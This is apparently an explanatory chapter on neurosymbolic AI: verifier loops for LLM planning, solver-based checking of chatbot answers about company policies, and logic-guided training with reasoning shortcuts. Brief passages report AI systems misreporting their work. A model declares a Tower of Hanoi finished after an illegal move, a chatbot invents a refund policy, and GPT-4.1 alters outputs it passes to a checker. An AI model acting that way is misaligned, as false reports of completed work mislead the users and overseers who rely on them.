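A system can also let the language model propose the plan and use the symbolic component only to check it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) calls this design LLM-Modulo, after a family of logic solvers. An exact verifier simulates the proposed plan step by step. If a step fails, the program adds the verifier's error report to the prompt, and the model tries again. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a plan or the attempts run out.

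In Blocksworld, a classic test for planners, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time. In one of Apple's puzzles, B lies on A in the first stack, D lies on C in the second, and the third place is empty. The goal is a single stack in the first place with D at the bottom, then B, C and A.

- Suppose the model proposes moving B to the third place, A on top of it, D to the first place and then B onto D.
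- The verifier reports that the fourth move is illegal, because A is lying on B.
- The model now proposes moving B onto D, A to the third place, B onto A, D to the first place, and then B, C and A onto D in that order.
- The verifier carries out all seven moves, finds the blocks in the right order and accepts the plan.

The verifier checks a plan, which is usually easier than finding one. It tests only the conditions it has been given, so a plan with needless moves will pass if the sole condition is that every move is legal.

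*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that the verifier should be a separate program, because models are good at suggesting plans but cannot guarantee that the plans are correct. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of a model's proposals are valid and that attempts are independent. With an exact verifier, the chance of finding a valid plan within five attempts is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%, and the verifier rejects every invalid plan. If the model instead judges its own plans, and accepts every valid one but also 80% of the invalid ones, only 45% of the plans it accepts will be valid, barely more than the 40% expected without any checking. Allowing more attempts does not raise that share, because the model stops at the first plan it accepts.

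Models can accept bad plans as correct. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints an attempt by the small model Qwen3-4B at a Tower of Hanoi with seven discs. The first 22 moves are correct, but the 23rd illegally puts disc 5 on top of disc 3. The model continues for another 40 moves and then states that all the discs are on the last peg. The puzzle needs at least 127 moves, so counting the moves would have exposed the mistake. In the running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues, telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. The 2024 paper on LLM-Modulo reviews earlier studies that cast doubt on models' ability to verify their own plans.

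Reasoning models can revise a plan before they submit it, which has improved results on planning problems. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple cite tests from 2024 in which OpenAI's o1 did significantly better than earlier models. The improvement was uneven, however, and in their own Blocksworld experiment DeepSeek-R1 solved only 44% of the puzzles with four blocks. The prompt made that test harder than necessary by asking for the fewest possible moves, even though the checker accepted any legal solution. Lawsen notes that finding the shortest plan is much harder in general than finding one that works.

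Stronger models propose better plans, so the loop with an outside verifier needs fewer rounds. The verifier is still useful where a wrong plan would have serious consequences. Even if a model is right 98% of the time, its output doesn't show which plans are in the other 2%. A verifier can identify them if someone has written down the rules correctly.

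## Company rules and logic puzzles checked by a solver

A verifier can check plans for a puzzle because the puzzle has few rules and people can write them down exactly. Employers, insurers and airlines, however, write their rules in ordinary English, and their chatbots sometimes get them wrong. Szeider cites Air Canada, which was liable for a refund policy its chatbot invented. One remedy closely resembles an expert system such as MYCIN, except that a language model drafts the rules and reads the questions, tasks that people did for MYCIN.

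### A leave policy in logic

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a guide to Amazon's commercial service of this kind, uses a parental-leave rule under which full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months are eligible. Suppose an employee writes, "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" and a chatbot answers yes.

To check the answer, a language model must first translate the rule into logic, which it can do long before anyone asks a question. It then extracts two facts from the conversation (full-time, 18 months) and one claim (eligible). In SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers that puts each operator before its arguments, the complete problem is:

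```
(declare-const isFullTime Bool)
(declare-const tenureMonths Int)
(declare-const eligibleForParentalLeave Bool)

; the rule: => means "if ... then"
(assert (=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))
            eligibleForParentalLeave))

; the facts from the question
(assert isFullTime)
(assert (= tenureMonths 18))

; the opposite of the chatbot's answer
(assert (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
(check-sat)
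```

The solver checks whether all the assertions can be true together. The facts satisfy both conditions, so the rule makes the employee eligible, but the last assertion is that the employee is ineligible. The solver therefore returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable). This means the chatbot's answer follows from the rule and the facts, because it cannot be false while they are true.

A program of this kind is called an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. One part searches combinations of true and false for statements such as "tenureMonths > 12". Another part checks the arithmetic and rejects combinations that no numbers can satisfy, such as a length of service that equals 18 months but is not more than 12.

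If the opposite of the answer is possible, the solver then tests the answer itself. If the answer is impossible, it contradicts the policy. If the answer and its opposite are both possible, the rules and facts do not settle the question.

| Facts in the question | Chatbot's answer | Can it be false? | Can it be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Yes | No | Yes | Valid |
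| Full-time, 18 months | No | Yes | No | Invalid |
| Full-time, no length of service given | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| Full-time, 3 months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Undecided |

The formula covers only employees who work full-time and have more than 12 months' service, and leaves open whether anyone else is eligible. The solver therefore doesn't reject the answer for the employee with three months' service, though most people would expect it to. To do so, it also needs the reverse rule, that anyone who is eligible meets both conditions. A single English sentence often means both rules, so whoever formalizes it has to decide whether the company meant "if", "only if" or both.

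### Logic-LM and LINC

Researchers first tried this method on logic puzzles. In *Logic-LM* (2023), by Pan, Albalak and colleagues, a language model translated each problem for a solver and could revise its translation. They reported an average improvement of 39.2% over immediate answers and 18.4% over chain of thought.

*LINC* (Olausson et al., 2023) combined a theorem prover with first-order logic, which can also express "all" and "some". It translated each problem into logic several times and took a majority vote over the prover's verdicts. With GPT-4, it scored 26% higher than chain of thought on ProofWriter, a set of machine-generated problems in short, regular sentences. On FOLIO, which has more varied sentences written by people, the two methods did about equally well but failed in different ways.

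Translation was a much bigger obstacle with real documents. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, ran Logic-LM and LINC on 1,689 checks of answers about policy documents. Logic-LM produced no usable translation in 1,149 cases (68%) and LINC in 696 (41%). Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, tested both on ContractNLI, a set of questions about contracts. Logic-LM scored 0% and LINC at most 16%, while chain of thought reached about 80%. The developers of rival systems ran these tests and may not have adapted the older programs to the new task. A missing translation is also fairly harmless, since nobody can mistake it for an answer.

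### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checker called Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc, which Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described in an earlier version of the same paper. ARc translates the rules once, in advance, so people can review the translated rules before anyone relies on them, whereas Logic-LM and LINC translate the rules again for every problem.

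1. A program splits the policy document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. If the syntax is wrong, the model receives the error and tries again.
2. The program merges variables with similar descriptions, such as "tenureMonths" and "monthsOfService", and combines the rules.
3. An automatic inspection flags unused variables and contradictory rules.
4. People read the rules, either in SMT-LIB or in structured English, and test them with questions whose answers they know.

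The structured English comes from fixed templates, so a language model cannot introduce new errors at this step. The solver can also generate test cases from the rules. For the leave policy, it could generate a case in which a part-time employee is eligible for leave. A reviewer who saw this case would notice that the reverse rule is missing.

To check a chatbot's answer, ARc has three language models translate the question and answer separately. A solver then compares the translations by logical meaning rather than wording. Suppose an employee writes "2 years" and two models record 24 months, but the third records 2. The 24-month reading has a confidence of two-thirds. By default all three models must agree, so ARc reports that the translation is ambiguous. AWS considers variable descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. A note that "tenureMonths" counts months and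 that 2 years equals 24 would probably prevent this disagreement.

The solver can find possibilities that language models overlook. An and colleagues give the example of a senior citizen with $35.40 who wants to visit a park in the low season, when admission costs $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and with 10% tax the total is $35.75. A chatbot replies that the money isn't enough, and both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 judged this reply correct.

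But the park also sells credit at 60 cents per dollar, which can cover up to half of the admission. Using credit reduces the discount to 25% and raises the price before tax to about $38.13. The visitor can pay $15 of this with credit bought for $9, which lowers the total with tax to $35.34. The two models had dismissed credit because of the smaller discount. The solver found the cheaper combination and returned it as a counterexample.

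### What the figure of 99% measures

AWS advertised the service with "up to 99% verification accuracy", and An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4%. The researchers use the word not in its logical sense but for a rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

The researchers tested ARc on 563 answers to questions about 59 documents, without anyone reviewing the rules first. Of these answers, 377 were valid. The researchers had made most of the other 186 invalid themselves, for example by reversing an answer or removing a necessary condition. ARc checked each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

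| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Answers that were not valid (558) | 10 | 548 |

ARc's soundness was 99.4% because 10 of its 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. But it approved only 15% of the valid answers, and those 10 errors made up 5.6% of its 179 approvals. If every valid answer it didn't approve is also counted as an error, its accuracy was about 42%. A checker that approved nothing would have 100% soundness, so the researchers also report the share of valid answers approved.

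The soundness rate also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If ARc kept the same error rates on 1,000 new answers, the results would be:

| Wrong answers among the 1,000 | Right answers approved | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers approved | Wrong answers withheld | Soundness | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 134 | 766 | 2 | 98 | 99.8% | 1.5% |
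| 500 | 75 | 425 | 9 | 491 | 99.1% | 11% |

Soundness barely changes between the two rows, but an approved answer becomes about seven times as likely to be wrong. An and colleagues chose their measure because companies that run chatbots want to know what share of all requests lead to a wrong approval. The last column is more useful to an employee who has just received an approved answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong.

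The researchers do not regard withheld answers as failures, because a chatbot can revise them or pass them to a person. On policies from six businesses, a language model revised its answers using ARc's feedback, and the share that ARc approved rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because ARc both gave the feedback and approved the answers. In a similar experiment on the 59 documents, the share that ARc approved rose from 10.5% to 23.6% in ten rounds. A panel of language models disagreed with more than 40% of those approvals, although the panel may have been wrong too.

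ARc held up better than the alternatives against repeated attempts. Fourteen of the questions had no answer in the documents. After up to ten revisions, ARc had approved an answer to one of them, the panel to nine, and a single model acting as judge to all fourteen.

### A model that reads the rules itself

Instead of using logic, a company could give a language model the policy document and ask it to judge whether each answer is correct. An and colleagues tried this on the same 1,689 decisions.

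| Checker | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three judgements by language models must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

Sonnet with reasoning approved almost four times as many valid answers as ARc in its strictest setting, and its approvals were only slightly less reliable. ARc with one translation did about as well as the panel of three judgements, which used no solver. So in this test the solver improved accuracy only a little, and ARc's low number of wrong approvals came largely from requiring three translations to agree. The comparison may understate what ARc can do, because nobody had corrected its rules. Models newer than Sonnet 4.5 would probably be better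 at both judging and translating.

*Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness, argues that even strong language-model judges accept too many wrong answers when fewer than 1% of results may break the rules, and concludes that the final check must be symbolic. ARc uses a symbolic final check, yet it approved 1.8% of the answers it should have withheld. A sound solver is therefore not enough to meet such a limit if a language model writes the formulas and nobody corrects them.

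The solver's clearer advantage is that people can inspect its work. For each approval, ARc returns the facts it extracted and the rules that prove the answer, and another program can repeat the proof. A reasoning model can also produce an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by translating each step of a model's chain of thought into logic and looking for the premises that step depends on. This can reveal when a correct answer rests on faulty reasoning.

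An interpreter or solver also applies whatever rule it receives, even an unusual one. Researchers at CosmicAI, a US research institute, gave 11 language models programs in which the plus and minus signs had swapped meanings or been replaced by unfamiliar symbols. The prompt stated the new rules, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro followed them reliably, and even it failed on programs with nested loops. Newer models may do better, but the test is relevant to company policies, which often differ from common practice. For example, a model may apply the usual notice period instead of the one in the document.

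### When the formula misstates the rule

Suppose the language model formalizes the leave policy with "or" instead of "and". A part-time employee with 18 months' service asks about leave, and the chatbot answers yes. The solver proves this answer valid and cites the rule. The proof is correct, but the employee is not entitled to leave under the actual policy. Agreement among three translations of the question does not expose the error, because all three use the same faulty rule.

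Smaller errors are harder to notice. If the model writes "at least 12 months" instead of "more than 12 months", the answer changes only for people who have worked there for exactly 12 months, and a reviewer's test questions may not cover them.

The formula can also omit something that matters. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who wants to submit homework late with a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, ARc might return a result of valid for the request. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated text, but ARc only reports findings and does not block anything, so the company's own software has to act on that warning.

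#### Reviewing the rules

An and colleagues studied how much review helps with Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins with a general rule that passengers get no refund if the flight operated and they didn't travel. Exceptions, such as for passengers denied boarding, come much later. The language model turned both passages into absolute rules that contradict each other, and ARc exposed the conflict when someone asked about denied boarding.

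Another passage allows a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but only the airline can clarify whether passengers who took the delayed flight also qualify.

Revising the rules took several hours of work. Afterward, ARc approved 20 of the 44 valid answers, up from 11, and wrong approvals fell from two of 18 to none. These figures probably overstate how well the revised version performs, because only about a third of the test questions had been set aside during the revision.

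Human experts also make mistakes when they formalize problems. Before using a benchmark of 101 constraint problems with reference solutions, Szeider had to clarify 31 ambiguous descriptions and correct 19 of the reference models. On the corrected benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 70% of the problems with direct prompting, and all of them when it could run and revise its solver code. Running the code exposes many errors, such as numbers too large for the solver, but it cannot resolve an ambiguous description.

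Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, doubts that people will review formal rules carefully. The paper is about program code, but it discusses ARc as an example. Livshits argues that unless the whole process is automatic, the people who have to confirm specifications and settle undecided cases become its weakest part, because developers who let AI write their code tend to accept every change. The size of the rule sets somewhat supports this concern. ARc's policy creator turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. A language model can draft the rules that builders of expert systems had to get from experts, but someone must still read them, and do so again whenever the policy changes.

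Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied policies that determine who may use which data in a cloud system. They found that language models explain such policies fluently but not precisely enough. Their tool first derives an exact description of the permitted requests, which a language model then simplifies. The tool counts requests to measure how closely the simplified version matches the policy, and uses the exact description if the match is too poor. In a user study, the tool raised policy reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%.

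#### Errors outside the rules

In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification of a policy rule, for example that a refund must go back to the account that made the payment. The model then writes a checking program in Lean and a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof rules out mistakes in the program, but the specification may still misstate the company's rule.

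Mistakes can also enter after the formulas are finished. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a model's output follows the user's instructions. In tests, the system wrongly accepted 23 outputs because GPT-4.1 had altered them while passing them to the checker. An ordinary program that copied the text without a language model could have prevented these errors. The system also wrongly rejected 18 outputs. Twelve of these rejections came from GPT-4.1's own judgements about meaning, and only one came from a constraint that was not in the instructions.

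### Checking the facts before the solver runs

CPUNeSy restricts which facts the language model may give the solver. In the leave example, the model could enter "isFullTime" and a length of service, but not "eligibleForParentalLeave", which only a rule may produce. Without this restriction, a model biased towards an answer could enter it as a fact, and the solver would confirm it. CPUNeSy also translates each question twice and withholds the answer if the results disagree. For contracts, another model call checks whether the text supports the facts behind the answer.

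Li and colleagues measured these parts separately on 240 legal questions that require a chain of two to four rules. In some questions, one link of the chain is missing, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

| Method | All questions | Questions with a missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| Model with the full chain of rules in its prompt | 87.9% | 75.8% |
| One translation and a solver | 98.8% | 99.2% |
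| CPUNeSy with two translations | 97.1% | 98.3% |

The solver accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The researchers examined twelve wrong answers that the model gave without CPUNeSy. In each, it had skipped exactly one link, which a solver cannot do. The extra checks did not raise the score, but CPUNeSy gave no wrong answers. It answered 233 questions correctly and withheld answers to the other seven.

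The benefit depended on the language model. The table shows results for K3, which gained the most. GLM gained nothing, while DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B scored 7.9 points lower with CPUNeSy than without a solver. Each of these two tended to make the same error in both of its translations, so both led to the same wrong answer.

Checking facts against the source had mixed results on ContractNLI. With DeepSeek, 252 wrong answers had passed the comparison of two translations. The source check withheld 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. With another model, Seed, it withheld 14 correct answers and only 8 of 128 wrong ones. The second model call can misread a clause the same way as the first.

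*Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) predicts that translating problems for a solver will not be worthwhile where direct answers are already accurate, or where translation errors are frequent but cannot be detected from the text or the solver's output. The method is most useful for problems with explicit constraints, where a single answer from the model is unreliable but a program can catch the model's translation errors.

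### Medical calculations and reports

Li and colleagues also used MedCalc-Bench, which tests standard medical calculations based on patient notes. A formula such as a risk score is easy to program, but the model has to find the right values in the note. The table gives results for Seed and then DeepSeek.

| Method | Contracts | Medical calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 79.6% / 79.9% | 66.1% / 71.5% |
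| Model with reference material in its prompt | 73.2% / 74.7% | 76.2% / 85.5% |
| CPUNeSy, withheld answers counted as wrong | 81.4% / 70.9% | 72.5% / 63.5% |
| CPUNeSy, only the answers it gave | 87.6% / 88.7% | 92.9% / 95.2% |
| CPUNeSy, with the same model answering the withheld questions | 84.9% / 83.3% | 90.1% / 90.4% |

On the medical questions, CPUNeSy was right more than 90% of the time when it answered, but it withheld 22% of answers with Seed and 33% with DeepSeek. When every question needed an answer, the best arrangement was to use CPUNeSy first and let the model answer the rest from the reference material. The model's answers have no proof, so Li and colleagues recommend that applications mark them clearly.

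Other developers apply formal checks to whole documents. *VERAFI* (2025) uses SMT-LIB policies, as ARc does, to check financial answers. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system for damage reports on medical devices. Before the language model writes the report, a logic program checks that the input contains enough information, such as the device's type, category and serial number. Afterwards, the system compares identifiers, dates and numbers in the report with the source. It accepts 03.11.2024 for 2024-11-03 but flags an altered serial number. Free text can't be checked this exactly, so a neural network scores how similar each statement is to the source.

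In tests, the system caught over 83% of invented identifiers, dates and similar details, and 72% of invented statements in free text. Up to one in six invented details got through even though a program can compare them exactly with the source. Before a program can compare a date, the system must recognise it as a date and match it to the right entry in the source, and the misses probably arose in those steps.

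## Training a network through logical rules

In the hybrid systems described so far, engineers finished training the network before connecting it to a solver, planner or checker. They can also make logical rules part of the training. The network can then learn to recognise things that nobody has labelled, because the rules and a known result exclude most interpretations of the input.

The standard demonstration uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two images and the sum of their digits, such as an image of a 3, an image of a 5 and the label 8. The training examples don't include labels for the individual images.

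### From a sum to its digits

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, presented a logic programming language in which a neural network can supply the probability of a fact. The program for this task has one rule:

```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.
```

In words, images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z equals X2 + Y2. The rule stays the same throughout. Training changes only the network behind `digit`, which has to learn what the ten digits look like. Each example goes through four steps:

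1. The network reads each image separately and gives a probability to each of the ten digits.
2. The logic program lists the pairs that add up to the label. For 8 there are nine, from 0 + 8 to 8 + 0.
3. The program multiplies the two probabilities in each pair and adds up the products: P(sum = s) = Σ_i p1(i) × p2(s − i).
4. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to raise the logarithm of this probability.

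Suppose that early in training the network gives the first image 60% for 3, 30% for 5 and 10% for 8. It gives the second image 50% for 5, 40% for 3 and 10% for 6, and practically nothing to the other digits. Only two pairs then contribute to the sum of 8:

P(8) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each score z_i that enters the softmax. For the first image it works out as

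∂ log P / ∂z_i = p1(i) × p2(s − i) / P − p1(i)

or the digit's share of the total minus its present probability.

| Digit in the first image | Probability now | Share of P(8) | Change to its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | +0.11 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

The score for 8 falls because an 8 would need a 0 beside it, and the second image looks nothing like a 0. This example alone cannot rule out a 5 followed by a 3, but other examples can, such as two 3s with the label 6. The program passes the gradient to the network, and standard backpropagation carries it through the layers.

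### How much the rule helps

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) compared this with a plain network that assigns the images directly to one of the possible sums.

| Task | Training examples | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two single digits | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Two single digits | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| Two single digits | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
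| Two two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two two-digit numbers | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two two-digit numbers | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

On single digits, DeepProbLog did almost as well with 3,000 examples as the plain network did with 30,000. With 300, its results varied widely from run to run. Much of the advantage comes from being given the rule for addition, whereas the plain network has to learn from examples that a 3 and a 5 make 8. The method is therefore most useful where data are scarce and someone can write down the rule.

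With the rule, a digit network trained only on single-digit sums also reached 93.4% accuracy on two-digit numbers. DeepProbLog tolerated bad labels better than the plain network did. When the researchers replaced 60% of the labels with random numbers, its accuracy fell only to 92.9%, compared with 52.7% for the plain network.

### The cost of adding up every possibility

Nine pairs are easy to list, but the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no concept. A driving task with 21 such concepts has about 2.1 million combinations. Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that satisfy a formula is #P-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

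DeepProbLog reduces the work by knowledge compilation. It turns the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications that share intermediate results. In the textbook example, Mary calls if she hears the alarm (50%) and either a burglary (10%) or an earthquake (20%) has set it off. Instead of listing all eight combinations, the circuit computes

0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.14

where the 0.9 prevents double counting when both happen. The circuit depends on the rules and not on the network's weights, so the program can build it once and reuse it. Single-digit addition needs only 19 circuits, one for each sum. For a simplified poker game, building a circuit took 1.3 seconds on average and using it, together with the network, took 0.05 seconds.

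Some formulas still produce enormous circuits. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review ways to avoid this. Some systems approximate the sum. Abductive learning avoids the sum by searching for the combination that would give the right label and is closest to the network's guess, then training the network as if that combination were correct. This can be faster, but training gets stuck at poor solutions more often.

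### Rules as penalties

A semantic loss uses the same sum as a penalty. The training procedure adds

−log (total probability of the combinations that the rules allow)

to the ordinary training error, multiplied by a weight that the engineers choose. As Belle and Marcus point out, it does essentially the same job as DeepProbLog when computing gradients. The two differ after training. DeepProbLog still runs its program to produce each answer, and an answer that conflicts with the rules has a probability of exactly zero. With a semantic loss, engineers drop the rules and the network answers alone, which saves memory and time.

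The network's outputs may then break a rule that they mostly satisfied in training. If the network puts 99% of its probability on permitted combinations, the penalty is only about 0.01, and training may reduce the total error more by improving something else. The penalty also covers only the training images. If the network is later given an image of a snowy street and outputs 90% for "red light" and 60% for "go", nothing in the running system compares the two.

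Logic Tensor Networks replace probability with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In the common product version, if A and B have the values a and b, then "not A" has the value 1 − a, "A and B" has a × b, and "A or B" has a + b − a × b. These values take little computation because there is no sum over combinations of true and false statements, but they can conflict with classical logic. For example, "red light or no red light" is always true, so its probability is 1, but if "red light" has the value 0.5, the fuzzy value of the whole statement is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Two logically equivalent rules can therefore train a network differently.

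After training, a Logic Tensor Network picks the most likely concepts and then the answer that best satisfies the rules. The result can still break a rule if the concepts conflict, for example if the network detects both a red and a green light where the rules allow only one. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) ranks assurances on a scale from networks trained without any requirements, through softened constraints like those in Logic Tensor Networks, to requirements built into the architecture.

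### Right sums from wrong digits

Even a system that never breaks its rules can misread what is in front of it. The rules relate symbols to one another, but only training relates the symbols to images. Researchers call this second link symbol grounding. (Makers of language-model products often use "grounding" for retrieving documents or citing sources, which, as Mättas and colleagues note, does not by itself tie a symbol to its meaning.)

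The DeepProbLog paper reports this problem in two tasks. In one, the third of three images showed the sum of the first two, and the network quickly learned to read every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. In the other, a poker game, 4 of 10 runs failed because the network swapped the labels of cards, such as queens and aces, or gave two kinds of card the same label.

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) formally defined a reasoning shortcut as an interpretation of the concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the intended one. Longer training does not remove it, because there is no error left to correct.

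A small example comes from Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*. The training data contain only the digits 0 to 4, in four sums:

- 0 + 0 = 0
- 0 + 1 = 1
- 2 + 3 = 5
- 2 + 4 = 6

One can treat these as equations, as *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) does with a similar task. Let r(2) be the digit that the network reads in an image of a 2. The first sum forces r(0) = 0 and the second forces r(1) = 1. The other two require r(2) + r(3) = 5 and r(2) + r(4) = 6, which are two equations with three unknowns. If the network can answer only 0 to 4, there are three solutions:

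| Reading | Image of a 2 | Image of a 3 | Image of a 4 | Result for 2 + 3 | Result for 2 + 4 | Result for 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| First shortcut | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Second shortcut | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

All three fit every label. The difference appears only with new pairs, such as 3 + 4, where the program adds correctly but has the wrong digits. Of the eleven pairs missing from the training data, each shortcut gets only 1 + 1 right.

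In the experiment, DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks all gave the right sum at least 90% of the time on the trained pairs, but identified only about 43% of the digits. On new pairs, almost none of their sums were right. Their confidence did not reflect these errors, and was off by about 70 percentage points for the digits, compared with 1 or 2 for the trained sums.

Training on every possible input does not always prevent shortcuts. In one of the 2023 experiments, the task was to determine whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, and the training set included all eight combinations. Each combination has the same answer as three others, so a network that processes the bits together can map each combination to any of four and still answer correctly. This allows 4^8 = 65,536 mappings, only one of which is intended. Under all three methods, every model that learned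 the task had learned a shortcut.

No model learned a shortcut when one network read each bit on its own. Such a network has only four possible readings (correct, swapped, always 0 or always 1), and only the correct one gives the right answer for every combination of three bits. Reading items separately also removed the shortcuts from digit addition with complete data, but it was not enough when the researchers trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits. With a semantic loss, the F1 score was then 99.3 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits. F1 penalises both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100.

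### Pedestrians and red lights

The same ambiguity matters more in traffic. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still stops whenever it should, so even a training set with every possible combination would not reveal the mistake. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

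Marconato and colleagues (2023) tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with 21 concepts and four actions (go forward, stop, turn left and turn right).

| Training method | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, only actions labelled | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a penalty for using few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With labelled concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
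| CBM-AUC, a network without logical rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Shortcuts do not explain all the errors in the first row, since the concept score reached only about 60 even with labelled concepts, though some of the labels were poor. But labelling the concepts raised that score by 21 points and made the actions slightly worse, so the system had been using wrong concepts to help choose its actions. The network without rules did about as well as the best versions with them. Here the rules added a guarantee that an action fits the detected concepts.

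Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, built synthetic street scenes to test the ambulance rule. Under this new rule, DeepProbLog's score for actions fell from 80 to 62 and that of Logic Tensor Networks from 82 to 72. Both systems' concept scores were below 50 even before the rule changed. An ordinary network fell from 93 to 47, which is less surprising because it contains no rules to replace. The best score under the new rule, 81, came from another network without rules, which used image features from CLIP, a model pre-trained on captioned pictures, so good general-purpose vision helped more on this test than having the rules.

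A safety guarantee about symbols applies to the real world only as far as the symbols mean what they are called. An engineer may prove that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true. If the network switches on `red_light` for people in the road, the proof is still correct but does not cover them. The system's explanations are also wrong, because it reports a red light where there is none. Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview that shortcuts do no harm if users need only the final answer and conditions stay as they were in training, but that is a strong assumption for a car.

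### Remedies and what they cost

The most reliable remedy is to label the concepts, which is the work the method was meant to avoid. Sometimes a few labels are enough. In one DeepProbLog task, images of two coins were labelled only by whether the coins showed the same side. Only 11% of runs learned the intended reading, but 92% did with ten additional labelled examples. On the 16 pairs of digits, a few labels did not help DeepProbLog alone, but combined with the penalty for using few values, they raised its digit score from 0.1 to 88.

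A second task can also remove the ambiguity. On one small set of digit pairs, DeepProbLog's digit score was 0 after training on sums, 37.6 after training on products and 99.8 after training on both. This approach requires a second set of labels and a task that separates the confused concepts. Extra examples of the same task can work too. In the four-sum example, adding 0 + 2 = 2 determines the value of the 2, which then determines the 3 and the 4. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) adds examples of this kind to test whether training methods use the extra information.

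Other remedies need no new labels. One requires the system to redraw each image from the concepts it identified and a description of the handwriting. In theory this would rule out both shortcuts in the four-sum example, because each gives two different digits the same name, and the drawing program could not distinguish them. But the method is hard to train, and on the 16 pairs it left the digit scores of all three methods at almost zero. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes having the network compare an image with a prototype, or typical example, of each concept.

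BEARS, the method in the 2024 paper, tries to reveal the shortcuts rather than remove them. It trains five to ten networks that all fit the labels but disagree about the concepts as much as possible. Strong disagreement suggests that the data do not determine what a symbol means. For DeepProbLog's digits, this reduced the error in confidence from 69 to 37 percentage points. Training time grows with the number of networks, and the disagreement does not show which interpretation is right. The method was also underconfident about the digit 1, even though the sum 0 + 1 = 1 determines it. BEARS may be most useful for choosing what to label. In a task with coloured shapes, asking people about the most uncertain objects raised concept accuracy above 90% after 50 questions, while random questions left it at about 75%.

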